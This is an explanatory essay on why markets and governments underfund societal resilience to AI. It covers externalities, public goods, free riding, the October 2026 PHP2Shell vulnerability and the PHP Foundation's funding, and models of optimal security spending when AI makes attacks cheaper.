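# Why societal resilience to AI is underprovided by markets and governments

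## What societal resilience to AI is and what "too little" means

Societal resilience to AI is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from artificial intelligence that is already in wide use. Examples range from a hospital's backup records to a government's vaccine stockpile. The idea comes from disaster management, where planners have long tried to judge in advance how well a town would cope with a flood or an epidemic. Companies, governments and charities all pay for some resilience to AI, but a frequent complaint is that they pay for too little. This is an economic claim that evidence can support or undermine.

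The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Resisting a shock means making it rarer or smaller beforehand. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers send in and refuse the dangerous ones, which hinders someone who has used AI to plan a biological attack. Absorbing a shock means keeping essential functions going while it lasts. If an AI system proves unreliable, a person who has to approve its decisions can catch the errors and carry on without it. Recovering from a cyberattack often depends on offline backups that the intruder cannot reach, which let the victim rebuild its computers without paying a ransom. Adapting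 means changing the system so that the next shock does less damage. To counter false content, for example, a legislature can make people legally liable for passing off AI-made video as real.

Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to a cyber incident are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. Most of their examples come from older hazards unrelated to AI, and they found little concrete evidence on how well the measures work against AI-related harm. Without that evidence, it is hard to show that more money would be well spent, and therefore that society spends too little.

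### Why safeguards inside the models are not enough

AI companies try to prevent harm at the source by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. These safeguards can work very well while only one or two companies have a dangerous capability.

Model safeguards become less effective as AI capabilities spread. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) takes up an argument by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues that training costs fall over time and more powerful systems go into use with no safeguards. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals out, and nobody can recall the copies. A careful company's safeguards then stop only attackers who use that company's model. DNA screening and offline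 backups work the same way whichever model an attacker used. Safeguards still give society time to prepare.

Society also needs resilience to accidents, which can happen without an attacker. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some systems have so many interacting parts, with so little slack between them, that a few failures will always combine in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safety devices engineers add. Firms are now putting AI agents, which act on their own and very fast, into such systems. Jackson concludes that planners should expect normal AI accidents.

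From there Jackson argues that resilience belongs at the core of national AI strategy. The benefits of advanced AI will arrive over many years, alongside losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and a country ends up with the difference. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the first country to reach advanced AI gains 100 and loses 40, while a slower but better-prepared rival gains 80 and loses 10, the rival finishes ahead, 70 to 60. Jackson's own scenarios are also hypothetical. They assume large benefits and vary the losses, so they show that resilience could decide the competition, but not how likely that is.

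If Jackson is right, firms and nations have a selfish reason to invest in resilience, but they may still invest too little. Much of the case for underprovision depends on who gets the benefits and who bears the costs, which Jackson deliberately sets aside except for differences between rival nations or firms.

### A test for "too little"

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone other than the person who made the decision. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail were still disrupted, so airline employees could not get to work and flight delays continued. A railway that had paid for a faster recovery would also have helped the airlines, at no charge to them.

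Some kinds of resilience are public goods, meaning that nobody can stop others from using them and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. For example, a published warning about a new pathogen protects people who paid nothing towards it, and any number of people can read it without using it up. Because people can benefit without paying, funding the laboratory that produces the warning is unlikely to be profitable.

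The last term is expected loss, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 2% yearly chance of $10 million in damage is an expected loss of $200,000 a year.

Society underprovides resilience when it stops spending even though another dollar would save it more than a dollar. In economic terms, the marginal social benefit exceeds the marginal cost, where "marginal" refers to the next unit and "social" means counting everybody. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of a crippling cyberattack. In such an attack, offline backups would spare the hospital $2 million of damage and spare patients, neighbouring hospitals and others a further $8 million.

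- The backups cost the hospital $100,000 a year.
- The hospital's own expected loss falls by 2% × $2 million = $40,000 a year.
- Society's expected loss, the hospital's included, falls by 2% × $10 million = $200,000 a year.

A competent, careful hospital manager who looks only at the hospital's accounts will turn the backups down, leaving society $100,000 a year worse off. If AI makes attacks easier and the probability doubles to 4%, the hospital's saving rises to $80,000, still below the price, while society's saving rises to $400,000. The manager still turns the backups down, and society's yearly loss triples to $300,000.

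In the example, the backups are worth their price to society at any attack probability above 1%, but to the hospital only above 5%, so they are underprovided between those two figures. Below 1% the manager is right to refuse, and a government that forced the purchase would waste money. Buying a second set could also be wasteful. If it would avert only another $3 million of damage, it would save $60,000 a year on average at the original 2% and cost $100,000. Whether there is too little spending can therefore depend on the probability of harm, and for many harms from AI nobody knows that probability to within a factor of five.

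### Why a small budget proves little

Bengio and colleagues compare known spending on resilience, much of it in grants and pledges of a few million or tens of millions of dollars, with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and the $500 billion pledged over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. This comparison does not pass the test above, because investment in AI reflects what investors hope to earn, not how much harm an extra dollar of resilience would prevent.

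Any count of resilience spending is also bound to be too low, because some of it isn't labelled as AI spending. A hospital's backups come out of its computing budget, and a vaccine stockpile comes out of a health ministry's. Some extra spending might achieve nothing, since few of the measures have been seriously tested. Some might do harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that tools for finding flaws in software help attackers as well as defenders.

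Gandhi and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure resilience directly. Their framework groups indicators into vulnerability (background conditions such as reliance on digital services), coping capacity (resources for the immediate emergency) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies). In a trial run on Australia, they could not say whether the country's resilience was adequate because there is no agreed standard of adequacy. They could still identify particular gaps, including medical stockpiles and the screening of orders for chemical and biological materials. Examining specific measures is probably the more promising way to look for underprovision. For each measure, one can ask what it costs and what it prevents, then check whether the people who decide on it bear the losses.

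### Who pays now

Firms pay mostly to protect themselves, and they don't always do that thoroughly. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their products create, so they have limited incentive to pay for everyone else's protection.

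Governments pay for research and some shared defences. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a project to translate old software from the language C into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers exploit. Philanthropic and corporate funding includes a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, and the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge to causes that include AI resilience.

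The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main office for testing and tracking advanced AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year and has about $15 million. The $15 million combines a 2026 appropriation of up to $10 million with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

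IFP's researchers worked out the staff needed for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre. Evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, monitoring AI progress and running the tests $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry and foreign standards bodies $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. Support staff, computing, contracts and overheads make up the remaining $32 million or so. A "limited" centre with basic tests and little outside contact would cost $26 million. The money would pay for knowledge that other defenders could use, which is only one part of resilience, and would not cover things like hospital backups or vaccines.

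The estimate covers the cost of the assigned work, and IFP doesn't put a figure on the benefit. It calls the spending an exceptional return on investment, but supports this by comparing the cost with that of one F-35 fighter jet. It also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of the government budget as Britain gives its own, but this doesn't show that Britain's share is the right one. A rough break-even calculation is more useful. The extra $69 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of a $6.9 billion disaster by one percentage point. A reduction of that size doesn't seem absurd for an office whose warnings could reach every bank and utility, though nobody has shown that it would happen. IFP's best evidence is anecdotal. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the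 federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

The centre's funding for 2027 is undecided. In the last enacted budget, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, told NIST's advisers in June that the administration had asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027 (IFP puts the request at $27 million). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Even if the bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money.

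The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a batch of its 2027 bills on 12 November. Its summary of the bill that covers NIST, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for the institute and no separate figure for the centre. Meanwhile, the government is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, and funding levels are still unsettled, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the stopgap also extends, to the same date, the law under which companies share information about cyber threats.

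The centre has problems besides money. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and that its staff report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The halt in publishing directly affects resilience, because a published finding is a public good and an unpublished one protects far fewer people, however large the budget behind it.

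Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team devoted to societal resilience. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets where AI agents trade. The team maps where people use advanced AI, studies which groups and systems are most exposed, builds ways to monitor the risks and tests possible remedies. It also supports outside researchers through a Challenge Fund. The team justifies public funding by arguing that government can study questions and develop remedies that "may not otherwise happen", which is the public-good argument. The sums are modest. Bengio and colleagues record seed grants from the institute of up to £200,000 each for protecting societal systems, totalling at most £4 million. Still, it is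 sensible to fund tests of remedies first, since without the results neither the British government nor anyone else can tell which larger purchases would be worth the money.

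## Why shared defences go unfunded: public goods and free riding

British officials justify their resilience research partly on the ground that nobody else would do it. The economist Paul Samuelson gave that argument its exact form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Someone buying a laptop compares the price with what the laptop is worth to them. One unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its worth is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Society should keep buying until

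MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is the benefit of the next unit to the first person, MB₂ the benefit to the second, and so on, and MC is what that unit costs.

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same free software. A security audit of it would cost $1 million and save each firm $5,000. The audit is worth 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million in total, but a firm that bought it alone would spend $1 million to save $5,000. Splitting the bill equally would cost each firm $1,000 and leave it $4,000 better off. But a firm would do better still by free riding, which means letting the other 999 pay and keeping the whole $5,000. Asking each firm what the audit is worth to it doesn't help much because, as Samuelson pointed out, people who expect to pay according to their answer have a reason to understate it.

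If a second $1 million audit would save each firm only $800, the firms would be right to refuse to pay for it, though to an outsider their refusal would look like free riding.

### Whose effort counts

In the audit example, a dollar contributes the same amount whichever firm spends it. Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), pointed out that many public goods work differently. He imagined a low island where each citizen maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others are. Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), distinguishing protection that depends on everyone's total effort, on the weakest link or on the best single effort.

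When people use AI tools to search shared software for flaws, the result depends mostly on their total effort, since each extra search may find something the others missed. Varian showed that in the simplest version of this case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, because by the time another hour of searching isn't worthwhile for that party, it isn't worthwhile for anyone else. That party still searches too little, because it ignores the benefit to others. A subsidy buys the most searching if it goes to whoever can search most cheaply, at present probably security firms and AI companies with strong models.

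Screening DNA orders is closer to a weakest-link problem. If nine companies refuse a dangerous order, the customer can try a tenth, so giving the nine more money for better screening achieves little. The money should go to the tenth company, perhaps as free screening software, or a government should require it to screen. Adding companies makes protection worse because it raises the odds that one of them is careless, whereas adding participants helps when protection depends on total effort.

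Repairing shared software depends on the best single effort. Once one team writes a repair that works, everyone can copy it, and ten poor attempts are no substitute. It therefore makes sense to pay one very capable team, and perhaps a second in case the first fails. The usual problem is that everyone waits for someone else to write the repair.

### When protection depends on a neighbour

Shared protection can fail even without free riding. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) begins with the example of an airline that checks all its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline accepted carelessly and transferred. Firms with linked computer networks have a similar problem.

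Suppose an unprotected firm has a 0.1 chance each year of a direct breach that costs it $1 million, and a 0.2 chance of letting an intruder through to its neighbour, which then suffers the same loss. The second number can be larger because an intruder may pass through a network without damaging it. Protection prevents both, but it doesn't stop an intruder who arrives from the neighbour over a trusted connection. A firm can lose the $1 million only once a year.

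If the neighbour is protected, protection saves the firm 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000 a year, so the firm will pay up to that much for it. If the neighbour is unprotected, the firm will suffer the loss through the neighbour one year in five, whatever it does. Its own protection helps only in the other four years, so it is worth 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000 a year.

At a cost of $90,000, then, the right decision depends on the neighbour. The firm's expected yearly cost is:

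| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| Firm does not invest | $100,000 | $280,000 |

There are two equilibria, meaning situations in which neither firm gains by changing its decision alone. If both firms invest, each pays $90,000. If neither invests, each expects to lose $280,000, made up of $100,000 from direct breaches and $180,000 (0.9 × $200,000) from contagion in years without a direct breach. A firm that invested alone would raise its own expected cost to $290,000. Two sensible managers could therefore go years without investing, although a short conversation and some trust would be enough for both to switch.

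When protection costs each firm between $100,000 and $280,000, both would be better off if both invested, but each prefers not to invest whatever its neighbour does. A phone call between them won't change that, so they need a binding agreement, a subsidy or a legal requirement.

With more firms, a small subsidy can lead all of them to buy protection. Each unprotected neighbour multiplies the value of protection by 0.8, so protection is worth $80,000 to a firm with one such neighbour and $64,000 to a firm with two. Suppose protection would cost three linked firms $70,000, $75,000 and $95,000. Each has two unprotected neighbours, so protection is worth only $64,000 to each and none of them buys it. Now a government gives the $70,000 firm slightly more than $6,000 towards protection, and that firm buys it. The $75,000 firm then has one unprotected neighbour, so protection is worth $80,000 to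 it and it buys too. The last firm now has no unprotected neighbours, so protection is worth $100,000 to it and it also buys. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping. The government can then withdraw the subsidy, because protection is now worth $100,000 to the first firm and costs it $70,000.

This argument assumes that a firm's protection is useless against infection from a neighbour, but protection often does help. An updated web server resists an attack wherever it comes from, so careless neighbours make updating more valuable, just as an outbreak makes a vaccine more valuable. Once most firms have updated, the rest can free ride. Tipping is worth looking for in tightly linked systems such as payment networks, but we shouldn't expect it everywhere.

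### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that sites such as Wikipedia and WordPress blogs use to build web pages on a server before sending them to the reader. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. News reports often shortened this to 70% of all websites.

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server. One flaw appeared when a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory and could let an attacker run code on the server. On one common type of server, the attack worked with default settings and no password. The other flaw could leave PHP using memory that belonged to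 an earlier request.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that is the language's main funder, gives the history of the first flaw in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. While repairing one of the problems the auditors reported, a developer noticed signs of the memory flaw. The security team drew up several possible repairs, but each risked breaking existing code, opening the way to a different attack or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, other work seemed more urgent, and the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

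AI changed which bugs were urgent to fix. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how Calif had used AI to turn bugs that seemed harmless in 2024 into working attacks.

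The foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority, and the developers arranged for the biggest web hosts to get it before the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the flaws' identification numbers leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Some hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The developers brought the release forward by a day.

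Government agencies urged owners to take their websites offline until they could install the fixes, Geller reported that day in *Critical PHP vulnerabilities expose vast majority of websites to potential compromise* (2026). Companies and governments shut down hundreds of sites, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). In Japan, the bank Mitsubishi UFJ, the airline ANA and the East Japan Railway suspended some internet services, and the National Tax Agency took its service down, according to AsiaOne's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026). Finland's state IT provider had found no break-in but closed government websites as a precaution and warned that restoring them could take weeks.

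The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. But the mass break-ins that many people expected didn't happen. Whittaker credits the early repairs at large hosts and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

Accounts differ on whether anyone exploited the flaw before the announcement. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director, told Reuters two days after it that the foundation had no evidence that anyone had. Whittaker notes that Amazon saw some exploitation before the announcement. The early attempts Cloudflare saw don't settle the matter, because they probably came after the leak.

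Two days after the release, somebody disclosed another PHP flaw that lets attackers run code on a server. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that the fix was still to come.

### The money behind PHP

Barron also told Reuters that she is the foundation's only full-time employee and that it has 14 contractors, most of them part-time (The Express Tribune, *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). Its board members are unpaid. The foundation doesn't own or govern PHP, and volunteers do much of the other work.

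The PHP Foundation (2026) reports receiving $730,534 in donations in 2025, or $645,191 after fees. It spent $784,376 and covered the difference from reserves. It had planned to spend up to $900,000 (PHP Foundation, *Impact and Transparency Report 2024*, 2025). Donations rose about 7% in 2025 but came from substantially fewer sponsors, 536 in all. If PHP runs only a million websites, surely an underestimate, the foundation spent 78 cents per site that year.

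The two-year delay is better evidence of underprovision than the small budget. Suppose more staff had repaired the memory flaw in 2024, and a routine update then had spared 100,000 organisations an hour each of emergency work in 2026. At $50 an hour, that would have saved $5 million, more than six years of the foundation's spending, without counting the closed tax service or the suspended railway sites. These numbers are invented, but an extra developer or two would look like a bad purchase only if the real saving were much smaller. More money might not have been enough, because a better-paid team that still needed everyone's consent could also have stalled. The security team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

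The PHP Foundation argues, however, that its existing funding made the response possible, because without it several people could not have worked on the repair full time, and eventually around the clock. PHP Architect's 25 November podcast episode, *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, likewise credits the funding with having PHP ready. Both were asking for donations, which is a reason to discount their claims a little.

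The dates support this. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project to secure open-source software, paid for a new security team. The foundation set up the team in May, three months before the alarm, and in July took on a developer to help with security reports. The fix was ready ten weeks after Calif's report. This is consistent with the complaint about underfunding, because past donations can have been very well spent while further donations are also worthwhile.

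It isn't clear how much donors gave after the emergency. On 23 October the foundation's donations page, Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*, listed two large new donors that month. The team at Chainguard, a security company, had given $50,000, and Patrick Brunner had given $12,000. The page shows the month but not the day, so either gift may have come before the flaws became public. Together the two gifts would cover about four weeks of spending at the 2025 rate. The podcast's appeal a month later suggests that the foundation had not received a great deal of money by then.

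AI is also adding to the PHP security team's work. Between July and mid-October the team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Barron told Reuters that proposed code changes had nearly doubled in a year but the number of contributors hadn't. A week before the emergency, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors doing its best with limited time.

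OpenAI and the security firms were willing to pay for the search, which also brings them publicity, while sorting through a hundred bad reports does not. For PHP at least, another dollar spent on checking reports and writing fixes would probably do more good than one spent on more searching.

### Shared defences that do get paid for

Some groups do pay for a public good despite the incentive to free ride, as the PHP Foundation shows. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). One member may have so much at stake that it pays for everyone. In the audit example, a firm that stood to save $1.2 million would buy the $1 million audit by itself, and the other firms would get it free.

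PHP's largest donors fit this description. Companies whose products rely heavily on PHP created the foundation in 2021, and within 11 days donations and pledges had reached an estimated $280,000 a year, according to WP Tavern's *PHP Foundation Gains Momentum with $280K Estimated Annual Budget on Open Collective*. JetBrains, which sells tools to programmers, promised $100,000 a year. By October 2026 it had given $476,670, and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, had given $762,500. Together that is $1.24 million, compared with $2.6 million from all donors up to the end of 2025. Olson would still expect too little money overall, since Automattic has no commercial reason to consider what a secure PHP is worth to a Finnish ministry.

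Olson's other explanation was the selective incentive, a reward that only contributors receive. The PHP Foundation sells company memberships for $12,000, $24,000 and $100,000 a year, with benefits such as a logo on its website and a seat on an advisory board. The memberships bring in some money, but the value of a logo is almost unrelated to that of secure software.

His theory explains the small donors less well. Nearly 800 have joined a tier that starts at $5 a month, which no sensible calculation of self-interest would justify. Presumably they feel grateful or think giving is fair. Their gifts are evidence against the bleakest version of the theory, though they haven't been enough to close the foundation's deficit.

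A club avoids free riding by limiting a defence to its members. Banks pay dues to the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates warnings about attacks, but outsiders miss warnings that would cost almost nothing to pass on. PHP's developers could in principle have charged the large web hosts for early access to the October repairs. This would have raised money, but it would also have given the developers a financial interest in making everyone else wait.

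Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes groups that maintained shared resources without a dominant member or much help from the state. Swiss villagers shared mountain pastures for centuries, and Spanish farmers shared irrigation water. They made their own rules, watched one another, and punished a first offence lightly. But they also knew who belonged to the group, while PHP's developers don't know who uses the language because anyone can download it without telling them.

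The Open Source Pledge uses part of Ostrom's approach. Companies that join promise to pay at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, and to publish what they pay (PHP Foundation, 2024). A firm with 50 developers would owe at least $100,000 a year. Publishing the payments lets others check that members keep their promise, but it puts little pressure on companies that never joined.

Taxes prevent free riding by removing the choice of whether to contribute. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses public money to support widely shared software. Besides the 2024 audit, it paid for 530 hours of work on the part of PHP that handles streams of data, and by October 2026 its fund was the foundation's third-largest donor, at about $214,000. The audit led a developer to the flaw, which supports the case for state funding. But when funders pay only for inspections, they leave the repairs to a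 team that is already short of people.

### AI safety as a global public good

German taxpayers paid for an audit that also helped Japanese railways and Finnish ministries. A government can compel its own citizens to contribute, but no world government can compel Japan or Finland. Scientists from China and several Western countries, meeting in Venice in 2024, called AI safety a global public good. If they are right, governments are in much the same position as the 1,000 firms. A country that expects to receive a tenth of the world's benefit from a safety measure has a selfish reason to pay the whole cost only if the total benefit is at least ten times that cost.

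How serious the free-riding problem is depends on the kind of safety. Reliability is hardly a public good, because a company that makes its model more reliable can sell more of it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would be a public good, but it depends on the best single effort, so one rich country or company might well pay for it alone. Keeping dangerous models from criminals is harder, because published weights cross borders freely and a great deal therefore depends on the least careful laboratory.

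Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses smallpox to show how countries have dealt with weakest-link problems. No country could safely stop vaccinating while the disease survived anywhere, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones eradicate it. The equivalent for AI would be to pay for better security at careless laboratories abroad, but that is hard to ask of governments that see those laboratories as rivals. Jackson's argument that resilience is a source of national advantage doesn't make it easier, since a government that accepts it has good reason to spend on backups for its own hospitals but much less reason to spend on defences its rivals can share.

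## How much to spend on security when AI makes attacks cheaper

Most security spending protects whoever pays for it, so banks and hospitals buy a good deal without prompting. The hospital in the earlier example could only accept or refuse one set of backups, but most organisations can choose how much to spend. When AI makes attacks cheaper, the right amount to spend changes, but it doesn't always rise.

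Gordon and Loeb (2002) built the standard model of this decision in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It needs the chance of a breach, the loss a breach would cause, and a curve that relates the chance to the money spent. One of their curves, in its simplest form, is

S = v / (αz + 1)

where S is the yearly chance of a breach after the firm spends z dollars, v is the chance if it spends nothing extra, and α measures how much each dollar achieves. If a breach costs L, the firm's expected yearly bill for protection and breaches together is z + vL/(αz + 1). The bill is smallest when the last dollar of protection saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

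z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose the firm faces a 20% chance each year of a $10 million breach, for an expected annual loss of $2 million. Let α be 0.000005, so the first $200,000 of protection halves the chance of a breach. The firm should spend about $432,000, which cuts the chance to 6.3% and the expected loss to about $632,000. Halving the chance again would cost another $632,000 but reduce the expected loss by only $316,000, so it makes sense for the firm to accept the remaining risk.

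### The 37% limit

In this example the firm spends 22% of its expected loss, and with this curve it should never spend more than 25%. Gordon and Loeb showed that for both kinds of curve they studied, a firm should never spend more than 1/e of its expected loss, or about 37%. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge independently proved that the 1/e limit holds for every "log-convex" curve. On such a curve, no dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it.

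To prove the bound, let X be the expected loss before any spending, z the best level of spending, and x the fraction of the loss that remains at z. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by $1, which is a fraction 1/(xX) of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that fraction, so x is at most e^(−z/(xX)). Rearranging gives z ≤ X × x ln(1/x). Since x ln(1/x) is at most 1/e, z is at most X/e.

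Some protection achieves little with the first dollars spent and a lot with later ones, and Kjell Hausken (2006) considered curves with this shape. Jan Willemson (2006) constructed a curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss, and by relaxing the conditions slightly he got close to 100%. For example, a firm might face an expected loss of $2 million. Rebuilding its network for $1.5 million would remove that loss entirely, but half a rebuild would achieve nothing. The full rebuild is worth buying although it costs 75% of the expected loss, and a manager who treated 37% as a ceiling would wrongly refuse it.

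### What cheaper attacks do to the budget

AI could make each attack more likely to succeed, which raises v. It could also help attackers get around the security the firm buys, which lowers α. The table below shows the example recalculated for each change. The right-hand column adds $20 million of losses that a breach would impose on customers and other outsiders, so it shows the best level of spending for society as a whole.

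| | Firm counts its own $10 million | Society counts all $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $432,000 | $895,000 |
| Chance of a breach doubles (v = 0.4) | $694,000 | $1,349,000 |
| Each dollar achieves a tenth as much (α = 0.0000005) | $0 | $1,464,000 |

When v doubles, the firm spends 61% more, but its chance of a breach still rises from 6.3% to 8.9%. Security budgets and losses can therefore rise together, even if every firm makes the right decision for itself.

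As α falls, the firm at first spends more, because it needs more protection to get a similar result. Its spending peaks at $500,000 when α is 0.000002, then declines. Once α has fallen tenfold, the first dollar only just pays for itself and the firm stops spending, although society would still want it to spend almost $1.5 million. Only after a thirtyfold fall would this kind of protection stop being worthwhile for society as a whole.

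Cheaper attacks can thus lead a firm to spend more on security or to stop spending, and in both cases it spends too little because it ignores outsiders' losses. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) shows that counting those losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected value. In the example, outsiders' expected loss is $4 million a year, so the gap can be at most about $1.47 million. The original gap of $463,000 is far below that limit, but the gap in the bottom row nearly reaches it.

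The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), likewise concluded that externalities may lead firms to rationally underinvest. How much they underinvest depends partly on how much of the outside losses courts make them pay. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to gauge both the size of those losses and the extent to which firms are liable for them. If lawsuits made the firm in the example pay $15 million of the outsiders' $20 million, it would choose to spend $800,000, and most of the gap would disappear.

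On Gordon and Loeb's other curve, S = v^(αz+1), security spending does little for a system that is almost certain to be breached. With the same α and the same $10 million loss, the firm should spend about $3.5 million if the chance of a breach is 95%, and nothing if it is 98%. Gordon and Loeb concluded that firms shouldn't necessarily protect their most vulnerable information first. If AI makes an old system that vulnerable, replacing it may be a better use of money than trying to secure it.

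A firm can also lower its risk by using less AI of its own. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends the model to a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. An AI agent with access to more data and systems does more damage when an attacker takes it over. If the firm can't restrict that access, it may deploy less AI as the AI becomes more capable, because the extra security burden outweighs the extra productivity. Many firms seem to be in this position. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave their agents more privileges than necessary.

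### Attackers who count their costs

Real attackers respond to profit, but the analysis so far has treated attacks as arriving at a rate nobody chooses. Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who can make repeated attempts and pays for each one. The defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defences before deciding how hard to try.

Suppose a breach is worth $1 million to the attacker, and each attempt costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of success against an unprotected firm. The attacker does best by making about 14 attempts, which gives a 96% chance of at least one success. If the firm cuts the chance per attempt to 2.7%, the attacker makes about 37 attempts, but the overall chance of a breach falls to 63%. A security team that sees more attacks after improving its defences may therefore be succeeding. Once the chance per attempt falls to about 1%, an attempt earns no more on average than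 it costs, and the attacker stops.

Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that point the price of deterrence. With the first curve above and a $10 million loss, this price is about $3.8 million. That is far more than the $432,000 in the original example, but worth paying because the alternative is an almost certain breach.

If AI cut the cost of an attempt to $1,000, the firm would have to reduce the chance of success to 0.1%, which would cost nearly $40 million. Spending less doesn't help enough either, because the attacker tries again, so the firm's best plan is to spend nothing and expect a breach. The amount the firm should spend drops from almost $10 million to almost nothing when the cost of an attempt falls below about $4,000. These figures are invented, but Ebel and Mitra found similar jumps when they varied how vulnerable a system was to begin with.

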